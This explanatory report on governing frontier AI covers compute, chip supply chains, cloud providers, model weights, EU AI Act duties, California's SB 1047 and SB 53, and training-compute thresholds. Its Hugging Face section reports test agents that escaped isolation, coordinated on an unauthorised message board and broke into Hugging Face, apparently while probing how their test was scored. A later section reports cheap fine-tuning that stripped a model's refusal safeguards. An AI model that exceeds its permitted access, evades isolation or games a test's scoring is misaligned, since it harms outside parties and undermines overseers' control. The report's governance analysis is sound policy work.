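# Governing frontier AI at the source: controls on training, computing power, model weights and access

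## Where in the making of an AI model can a government intervene?

Frontier AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and agreements that governments and companies use to try to steer the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These systems are built on foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can support many different applications. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time.

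Most AI rules govern particular uses. An application-level rule of this kind may classify software that ranks job applicants as high-risk and impose duties on the firm that sells it and the employer that runs it. An infrastructure-level instrument acts earlier, on chips, data centres, training or access to the model, whatever the final use. Governments have turned to such instruments since the early 2020s. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

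Chip designers, equipment makers, chip manufacturers, data-centre owners and a developer all help bring an AI model to its users, and often a separate company builds the final product. A government can order any of them to provide information or to withhold a product or service. What it can learn and how many firms it has to deal with vary greatly from stage to stage.

### Training, weights and inference

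Current AI models are artificial neural networks, which are very long calculations whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the developer runs large amounts of text, images or other data through the network, and software gradually adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. The computing power used is called compute. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations in its training run. It grows with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of times the developer passes the data through the network. The EU's extra duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

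Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), one copy of a frontier model may need only a few dozen chips, whereas training takes thousands or tens of thousands. But with millions of users, inference adds up to most of the world's AI computing; Amazon's cloud division once estimated it at 90% of its own workload. A government that looks for large concentrations of chips will therefore find big training runs and mass-market services, but will probably miss someone running a single copy.

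### From the factory to the data centre

The first place a government can intervene is chip design. Nvidia, a US company, held over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), according to figures from 2021 and 2023 that Sastry and colleagues collected. Most developers train their models on these chips. The figures exclude specialised chips such as Google's tensor processing units, so Nvidia's share of all AI chips is smaller. Google also sells its units to other data-centre operators, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). A chip designer knows who its customers are and what each chip can do, and a government can base rules on both.

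Nvidia sends its chip designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The machines for the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars, so a rival could not appear quickly. Some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently. Even so, the supply of EUV machines is the narrowest point in the chain at which a government could withhold something, and Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that US export controls reach it.

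One company also dominates fabrication. In 2020 the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had about 90% of the foundry market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, a label for the more advanced generations of chipmaking, and Samsung had the rest. More recent figures lump all generations together, old and new. On that measure TSMC's share rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, as Chang and Huang (2026), in *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, reported. It then reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which drew on the market researcher TrendForce. Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4% in the same quarter, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). A different research firm, Counterpoint, put TSMC at 75%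 for the third quarter, a figure that appears in Lahiri (2026), in *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*

These totals include many older and simpler chips. TSMC earned 79% of its wafer revenue from processes of 7 nanometres or finer in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, so its share of the market for advanced chips is probably higher than its overall share. Memory is another bottleneck, though more companies share it. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together took 87% of revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, in the same quarter, based on shares reported in UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). That figure includes memory for phones and laptops as well as the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI chip.

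The finished chips go into data centres. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a size that Amazon announced in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Such a data centre can cost several billion dollars and needs permits and a large power connection, so officials have several chances to notice it. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

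A few developers own their data centres, but most rent chips from cloud companies. Amazon had 26% of the cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures published by TelecomTV. Together the three firms hold 61%, which gives them much less control over their market than ASML or TSMC has over its own. The shares are also shifting. Amazon's fell by three points in a year, while ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each, SpaceX at 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2% each. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) notes that Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time. Both companies also build frontier models, which complicates any rule that relies on the cloud supplier to monitor the developer. The shares are only a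 rough guide to who controls AI computing, since AI-specific services make up about a third of the market.

Cloud companies already keep most of the records that a regulator would want. For billing and fraud detection, they log chip type, hours of use, how the chips are connected, power draw and network traffic, as Ansari describes. A regulator could ask for these records without seeing the customer's data or code. A cloud company can also check a customer's identity and close the account. But each company sees only its own machines, so none has a complete record of a customer who splits a job among several providers or buys chips outright.

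### From the training run to the user

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues counted only tens of organisations at the frontier of model development. These organisations are easy to name, but it is hard for outsiders to tell what they are training. The US government typically learned of a new model when its developer announced it publicly, until President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

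A training run ends with a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, and an outsider without the data or expertise to train such a model can still steal a copy. What a government can do next depends largely on what the developer does with the weights. If the developer keeps them on its own servers or a cloud company's, the model is a hosted model, which users query over the internet without ever holding a copy. The host can keep logs, refuse certain requests, cut off a user or withdraw the model, and regulators can require it to do any of these things.

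An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it privately and train it further, including in ways that weaken its safeguards, often at little cost. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call releasing a model this way irreversible, because the developer can no longer control it. A regulator could intervene before publication. Afterwards it could act against users it can find and websites that offer the weights, but copies would remain.

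The last stage has by far the most participants. A deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, builds the model into a product or uses it internally, and the users are its employees or customers. Authorities that already supervise banks and hospitals can see what the system does there and forbid harmful uses, but they can see little of how the developer trained the underlying model.

### Why computing power attracts regulators

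Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute a better target for regulation than the other ingredients of AI. The paper's nineteen authors, several of them at OpenAI, did not all endorse every claim or policy in it.

Compute is detectable because large-scale training needs the buildings and power supply already described. But an owner could hide chips underground or inside another industrial site. Most large data centres also hold general-purpose hardware, so a satellite picture of one does not show whether anyone is training a model there.

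Computing power is also excludable, because whoever physically holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Two users also cannot use the same computing capacity at the same time. A government can therefore give people compute as well as withhold it, and the United States and the United Kingdom both have public programmes that offer it to researchers who could not otherwise afford it.

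The third property is that compute is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and look up the speed of each chip model. Executive Order 14110 asked for reports on clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, and on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at the reporting limit could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real clusters run slower, but a regulator can use this arithmetic to roughly estimate who could carry out a training run of a given size. How well the number of operations indicates danger is a separate question that belongs with the discussion of legal thresholds.

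Finally, the supply chain for compute is concentrated in a handful of firms, so a government can influence the whole market through them. This mostly helps governments that have authority over those firms or influence over the countries where they operate.

Unlike computing hardware, a dataset or a published method can pass from one computer to another at almost no cost, and the original owner still has it. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and data and algorithms low or medium on each. Talent fares little better, since officials cannot readily measure it and civil liberties rightly limit how far they may control it. Trained models rate low for detectability and quantifiability, medium for excludability, and high for concentration, because so few organisations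 produce the leading ones. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the high rating for concentration fits the point above that a government has only a few developers to deal with until the weights leave their control.

Controls on compute can restrict access to any given level of AI ability only temporarily. Pilz and colleagues explain why with a simple model. An investment *i* buys a number of operations that depends on the price of hardware, *b = f*ₕ(*i*). Those operations yield a performance that depends on the quality of the algorithms, *p = f*ₐ(*b*), so *p = f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better over time, so the cost of reaching a given performance falls. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

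Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect: more and more people can afford what only the leaders could afford before. The same improvements also give the leaders better results, a performance effect that keeps them ahead unless performance on the task has a ceiling. If the argument is right, controls on the largest users of compute will cover new and dangerous abilities when they first appear, but will not permanently stop others from acquiring them. The value of the controls then depends on how long they delay that spread and what a government does in the meantime.

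Ansari also argues that chipmaking will soon no longer be concentrated enough to support controls. TSMC's rising share of the world market since 2024 gives no sign of this so far, but the change could easily happen without showing up in that figure. SMIC could weaken US controls without overtaking TSMC if it made enough good chips for Chinese developers. Its sales grew by 20% in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

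### From notification to prohibition

Once a government has picked a stage, it must decide how strict to be. The mildest instrument is notification, which lets a company go ahead but requires it to tell the authorities what it is doing. A duty of care also requires the company to take precautions and answer for them. In an audit, an outsider tests the model or inspects the records. The company can begin without permission under any of these, but under a licence it may not start the training, sale or release until an authority agrees. A cap sets a quantity that nobody may exceed, however careful they are. A prohibition bans an activity or a transaction, either for everyone or for named parties.

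The table gives examples from Sastry and colleagues and from Ansari. Several of them are only proposals.

| Instrument | Chips | Data centres and cloud | Training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Proposed international chip registry | US reports on large clusters (order revoked in 2025) | US notice of runs above 10²⁶ operations (order revoked in 2025) | EU reports of serious incidents |
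| Duty of care | | US identity checks on foreign cloud customers (in the order revoked in 2025) | EU risk assessment and mitigation for models above 10²⁵ FLOP | |
| Audit | | Proposed privacy-preserving checks on workloads | | UK AI Security Institute tests before release (voluntary) |
| Licence | | | Proposed licence to use large amounts of compute | |
| Cap | Proposed limits on connections between chips | | Proposed FLOP caps that halt a run at a set total | |
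| Prohibition | US ban of October 2022 on selling leading AI chips to Chinese organisations | | | |

A stronger instrument is not always harder to run. Notifications and caps mainly require counting, and compute is fairly easy to count. A duty of care or a licence requires officials to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, which is harder because the methods for testing dangerous abilities are still immature. Notification also creates a security risk, because a government file on the location and capacity of every large cluster would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The agency that collects this information has to be able to protect it.

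The United States has gone furthest with chips, banning some sales outright, while its own developers faced only a reporting requirement that lasted little more than a year. This is partly because a chip has a known specification and buyer, whereas banning a training run requires officials to decide that a model is too dangerous before anyone can test it. The politics also differ, because the chip ban was meant to burden mainly a foreign rival.

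## Why do rules on applications not reach the companies that build the models?

Application-level rules apply at the end of the supply chain that starts with the chip factory. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a detailed set of such rules for high-risk systems. These rules reach the developer of the underlying model only indirectly, through its contracts with customers.

### How the EU's high-risk scheme works

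The Act classes a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The second is when its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, detecting cheating in exams and predicting criminal offences. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) points out that the Act has no general definition of high risk and sorts systems by their function.

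Function here means intended purpose, the use that the seller describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this in 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the seller must decide whether a system is high-risk before putting it on the market, so a tool can be high-risk before anyone has used it. It also stays high-risk if a person makes the final decision. A seller can argue that a tool for a listed use poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons and register the tool. This exception does not cover tools that profile people, as software for ranking job applicants usually does.

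EU law calls the company that puts a system on the market its provider. Before the first sale, the provider must identify risks, check the quality of any training data, build in automatic logging and make the system appropriately accurate and secure. It must then complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists the remaining steps: a signed declaration, the CE mark and registration. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may need an outside body to do it.

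After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents to the national authority. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). An employer must also inform its workers before using a high-risk system on them (European Commission, *Article 26*).

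These duties do not bind anyone yet. Those for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The new date for products under safety law is 2 August 2028. Legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a 2027 hiring tool for years without any assessment. The supplier might end the exemption by replacing the model inside the tool, but only if the authorities treated that as a significant change in design.

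### A product without an intended purpose

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, when a typical AI product did one job that its seller could specify. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, in the middle of the negotiations. As Carey describes, the negotiators then had to decide how the law should cover models that could do many tasks they had not been specifically trained to do.

A carmaker can specify the roads, speeds and weather in which an automated driving system has to work, and test it in those conditions. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt et al., 2024) considers it practically impossible to write such a specification for a foundation model. The model's possible uses are so varied that the damage it might do is also hard to list in advance. For this reason, the negotiators of the EU AI Act discussed classifying all foundation models as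 high-risk, but they settled on separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

For applications, the legislators kept the idea of intended purpose but shifted responsibility to whoever gives a system a high-risk purpose. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants does this, and so becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the chatbot company must then supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and give the employer access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use would probably be enough.

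Carey sees a gap between the Act's rules on models and its rules on systems. The Act recognises that a powerful model can pose large-scale risks, but those risks become real through the systems people use, and most duties on systems apply only to those with a listed purpose. A general assistant with millions of users may therefore escape close supervision as a system, even if the model inside it is subject to the strictest duties.

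### A hiring tool on a rented model

A software firm can sell a tool for ranking job applicants without having a model of its own. It rents a hosted model, sends each application to the developer's servers with instructions on what to look for, and turns the model's answer into a score. Under the Act, the software firm is the provider, an employer that buys the tool is the deployer, and the model's developer is only a supplier.

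Both the software firm and the employer can test the finished tool. They could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for names that suggest different ethnic origins. If names don't affect the ranking, each group should rank higher in about 500 pairs, leaving ties aside, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about 30. A result of 600 to 400 would be strong evidence of bias. The employer can also check whether the people the tool ranks highly do well in the job.

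Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, agrees that a provider can in principle measure a finished system's performance without its suppliers' help. Finding the cause of a fault is harder. A bias against certain names might come from the model's training data, the developer's later adjustments or the software firm's instructions. The firm can rewrite its instructions and retest, but it cannot inspect the training data, and it sees the developer's bias tests only if the developer shares them. It typically has no access to the logs on the developer's servers, and it may never hear that another company's product built on the same model has shown the same fault.

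The firm cannot change the weights of a hosted model on its own. It can remove names from applications before the model receives them, filter the answers, require human review or switch to another supplier. If the developer updates the model, the firm's old test results may no longer hold. The employer has even fewer options. It can choose the cut-off score and tell its recruiters how far to rely on the ranking, or stop using the tool.

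Article 25 is meant to help by requiring the provider and each supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaches. However, the Act's preamble protects suppliers' trade secrets, and the provider may not know all its suppliers if, for example, an intermediary combines several developers' models into one service for analysing job applications.

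Schnurr proposes that each company should pass information to its own customer under their existing contract. Article 25 would require this only of suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. The arrangement would be easier to run than a separate agreement with every supplier, but a developer two steps up the chain would owe the software firm nothing directly. The paper is part of a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, although Schnurr alone is responsible for its views.

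Even a perfect agreement with the developer would only give the software firm information. The firm would still have no say in what the developer trains, how well it protects the weights or which dangerous abilities it tests for. The developer has usually made those decisions before the two companies sign anything.

### The arguments for going upstream

A single developer may supply thousands of applications, all of which can inherit the same flaw. If the developer corrects its hosted model, that can fix the flaw in every application using it. Under application-level rules alone, each firm has to find the flaw for itself. This argument is strong for flaws that matter almost everywhere, such as a simple way to get round the model's refusals, but weaker for flaws that matter only in certain settings. A preference for confident writing may be harmless in a marketing tool but unfair in a hiring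 tool, and the developer may never think to test for it.

The hiring example also supports the separate argument that deployers lack both information and control. Lack of information could justify only a duty to disclose, which Article 25 already imposes in part. Lack of control could justify more, because a deployer that learns of a flaw in a hosted model still cannot repair it. A deployer with the weights of an open model can try, but may lack the expertise or data.

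Nobody can recall model weights once they are public or stolen, so a government that wants to keep a model from criminals has to act before the weights leave the developer. Rules on applications work on firms that sell and use products openly, but a criminal group with a downloaded copy will ignore requirements such as conformity assessments. Acting early helps less if others could soon train a similar model, and it helps little if the model's abilities are already widely available.

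Nobody who builds on or uses AI models decides what a developer trains, or when. Software firms and employers choose among the models on offer. Their spending influences developers, but no customer can pay to prevent a rival developer's training run. Unless a government steps in, the decision rests with the developer and those who finance and supply it. A government would not necessarily decide better, since officials may know much less than the developer about what a new model is likely to do.

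### The Hugging Face incident

AI systems can also cause harm while their developer is still testing them, before any application exists. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out and took steps to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

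The agents were taking part in a test of their cyber abilities. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Some 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

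OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

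A rule on applications would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because there was no product or deployer and Hugging Face was not a customer of the system. The AI Act also exempts most research and testing done before a system or model goes on the market. Other laws still applied, since breaking into computers is a crime in many countries and victims can sue for damages. But these laws mostly take effect after the harm, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents.

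The incident is good evidence for rules on how developers isolate and monitor systems under test, and for a duty to report failures quickly. It gives less support to limits on training, because better isolation might have prevented the attack without any change to the models.

### The case for staying downstream

The main objection to upstream rules is that the harm a model does depends on how people use it. Mock and colleagues point out that software that recognises pedestrians for an automated car must be far more reliable than software that recommends purchases in an online shop. A system that decides on loans must meet high standards of fairness, which matter much less for quality control in a factory. Aims such as reliability and fairness can also conflict, and the right balance depends on the application's purpose. The paper compares this with ordinary software, where programmers would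 not stop testing a program because a foundation model had written some of its code.

If this is right, a regulator cannot certify a model as safe without knowing how it will be used. Mock and colleagues do not go that far. They want reviewers to examine both the foundation model and the application, partly because firms can now build applications so quickly that careful testing may not happen.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, extend the argument to deliberate misuse in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A developer cannot tell from a request for a persuasive email whether the sender wants to advertise a product or defraud someone. It would turn away many honest users if it refused all such requests, and help some criminals if it granted them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build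 a computer that nobody can misuse. They would therefore put the main defences downstream, in places such as email filters and web browsers.

They also oppose policies that would restrict powerful models to a few approved companies. Such policies become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they leave everyone dependent on a small number of models with the same weaknesses. This complicates the argument about shared flaws, because if upstream rules drove smaller developers out of the market, each remaining flaw would affect more people.

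Similar objections featured in the defeat of SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down any copies under their control. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

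Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also argued that the bill could have given the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

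Other critics worried about the bill's effect on research. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that it would hurt universities and small companies. Few if any universities could spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill would hardly have applied to them directly. But many researchers rely on open-weight models from large companies, which might have published fewer of them if they were held responsible for what others did with the weights. Nobody can say how large this effect would have been, because the bill never came into force.

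One of Newsom's two main objections was that small models can be as dangerous as large ones. If so, a law needs a better test of which models to cover, but it could still apply to developers. His other objection, about high-risk settings, applies well to discrimination and medical errors but poorly to the harms named in SB 1047, because someone who uses a general assistant to prepare an attack on a power grid will not follow instructions and keep records as a deployer would. Newsom did accept some rules on developers a year later, when he signed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models.

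Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing where defenders can respond quickly. A company can update an email filter within hours, but developing and distributing a vaccine against a new disease takes many months. Their point about missing context also does not apply to the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was running the test itself. The remedies they favour for unreliable AI systems, such as monitoring and tight limits on access, would have helped, but only OpenAI could have applied them. They also support more transparency and incident reporting, so they disagree with advocates of upstream rules mainly about restricting who may build or release a model.

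### When customers modify the model

Many companies change a model before they use it. They may fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or connect it to software that lets it do more. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another organisation's foundation model in such ways. These developers range from individuals to large corporations, and their work makes it harder to separate those who build models from those who apply them.

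A modification can raise the risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards. If the original developer trained a model to refuse requests for help with obtaining chemical weapons, a downstream developer might undo that training. In an experiment cited by Williams and colleagues, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own service. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, removed much of the model's tendency to refuse. Ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less severely, so a developer can weaken them by accident. Developers may have improved their fine-tuning services since then, but that would not protect open-weight models.

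A regulator that looks only at the original developer will miss these changes. The original developer cannot foresee every modification, and the downstream developer may know too little about the model to recognise problems. If the software firm in the hiring example fine-tuned a model on an employer's past decisions, the model could pick up old prejudices and lose some of its safeguards. The firm would probably check for prejudices, because it sells a hiring tool, but might never test the safeguards.

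Williams and colleagues compare three ways a government could respond when downstream developers modify a model. It could regulate those developers directly, for instance by requiring them to test modified models for new dangerous abilities. This would target the party that made the change, but could bring a very large and varied group under the law. The government could instead require the original developer to guard against harmful modifications, perhaps by limiting what customers may change. That would keep the number of regulated firms small, but some harmful changes would get through and original developers might become too restrictive. The mildest option is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify who is liable when a modified model causes harm.

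They recommend that governments start with guidance and include protection against harmful modifications in any rules for the original developers. They would add duties for downstream developers only where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Such cases are hard to identify in advance. SB 1047 would have treated a company that fine-tuned a covered model as a developer only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Such a limit spares small firms, but it would also have excluded a modification as cheap as the one Qi and colleagues made.

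### Discrimination by a single employer

Rules on developers, however strict, cannot prevent some harms. An employer could tell the hiring tool to favour applicants with no career gaps, even if the model in it had passed every test for bias. Parents who took time off to look after children, most of them women, would then rank lower. The model would be working as its developer intended, and changing it would not help.

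The developer's servers process the job applications, but the developer does not normally learn whom the employer interviewed or hired, and giving it that information would create a privacy problem. The evidence is in the employer's records, which a court or an equality body can request, and the remedy is for the employer to drop the criterion. Similarly, a hospital may use a sound diagnostic tool on patients quite unlike those it was tested on, and only someone who knows the hospital is likely to notice.

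The AI Act lets member states pass laws that protect workers more strongly when employers use AI, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Existing laws against discrimination also apply, whether a person or a program ranks the applicants. Until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, a rejected applicant in the EU who suspects discrimination will have to rely mainly on those laws and on data protection law.

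## How does a law decide which models to cover?

A law that puts duties on the developers of powerful models has to define which models it covers, ideally by a criterion that developers can check before training starts. Legislators in the United States and the European Union have mostly chosen training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. They set a threshold, and the law applies to developers whose models exceed it.

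### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a developer can estimate the figure with one multiplication:

*C ≈ 6 × P × D*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of weights (also called parameters), and *D* is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits the text into. For each token, the network performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per weight for each token.

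Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well under half of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

The formula suits dense models, in which every weight helps to process every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights enter the formula. A model with 600 billion weights that used 40 billion at a time would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same 15.6 trillion tokens. It would be larger than Llama 3.1 405B but fall below the EU's threshold.

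A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. If each chip has a top speed of 300 trillion operations per second and runs at half of that, the total is about 10²³ FLOP. A regulator could check such an estimate against the cloud company's records.

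### Where legislators have drawn the line

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it means | Does it cover Llama 3.1 405B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in January 2025) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Developer reports to the government | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest | Yes |
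| California's SB 53 (signed in September 2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Basic duties, with heavier ones if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million a year | No |

The American order set a lower threshold for models that work on DNA or protein sequences because they are usually much smaller. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) were unsure whether a lower threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so many laboratories could reach the threshold. There is also little research on whether more compute makes these tools more capable, and data quality seems to matter more.

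For general-purpose models, the EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ to cover the leading models of the day, while the United States set its threshold at 10²⁶ to cover only the next generation. In mid-2024 a few models had passed 10²⁵, but no developer had officially reported one above 10²⁶. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers would cross the tenfold gap between the thresholds in roughly 20 months.

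Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model that crosses the computing-power threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins.

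A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties apply while the Commission decides. Promising good safeguards is not enough, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The developer can instead try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, since high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed theirs. The Commission expects that level to rise over time, so a model trained with just over 10²⁵ operations should have a better case today than in 2024.

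The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of weights, the training data and the number of users. The Commission can therefore include a small but unusually capable model, provided it finds out about the model.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. As of September 2026, the threshold was still 10²⁵.

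### What counts towards the total

The formula covers a single training run, but developers now also fine-tune a model, train it on text written by other models and reward it for correct answers before they release it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must therefore generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If it generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the operations spent on all 100.

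The developer may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers. It may also leave out the original training of a larger model that it distils into the new one. These exclusions keep the calculation manageable, though some of the excluded work improves the final model.

Estimates may be off by up to 30%. A developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act.

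The guidelines use compute for two further decisions. One is whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's indicator is that the model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can produce language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech would not qualify, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, because it performs only one task.

A law must also decide when a downstream developer becomes the provider of a model it has modified. In the Commission's view, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. A company could therefore use more compute to modify that model than the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold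 for systemic risk without becoming responsible for the result. If a company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Like the fine-tuning limit in SB 1047, the EU rule would not cover a change as cheap as the one that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards.

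### How many models are over the line?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It names another 22 that probably fall below that threshold but might reach it. As of November 2026, its list included no models released after mid-2025, so the true number is certainly higher.

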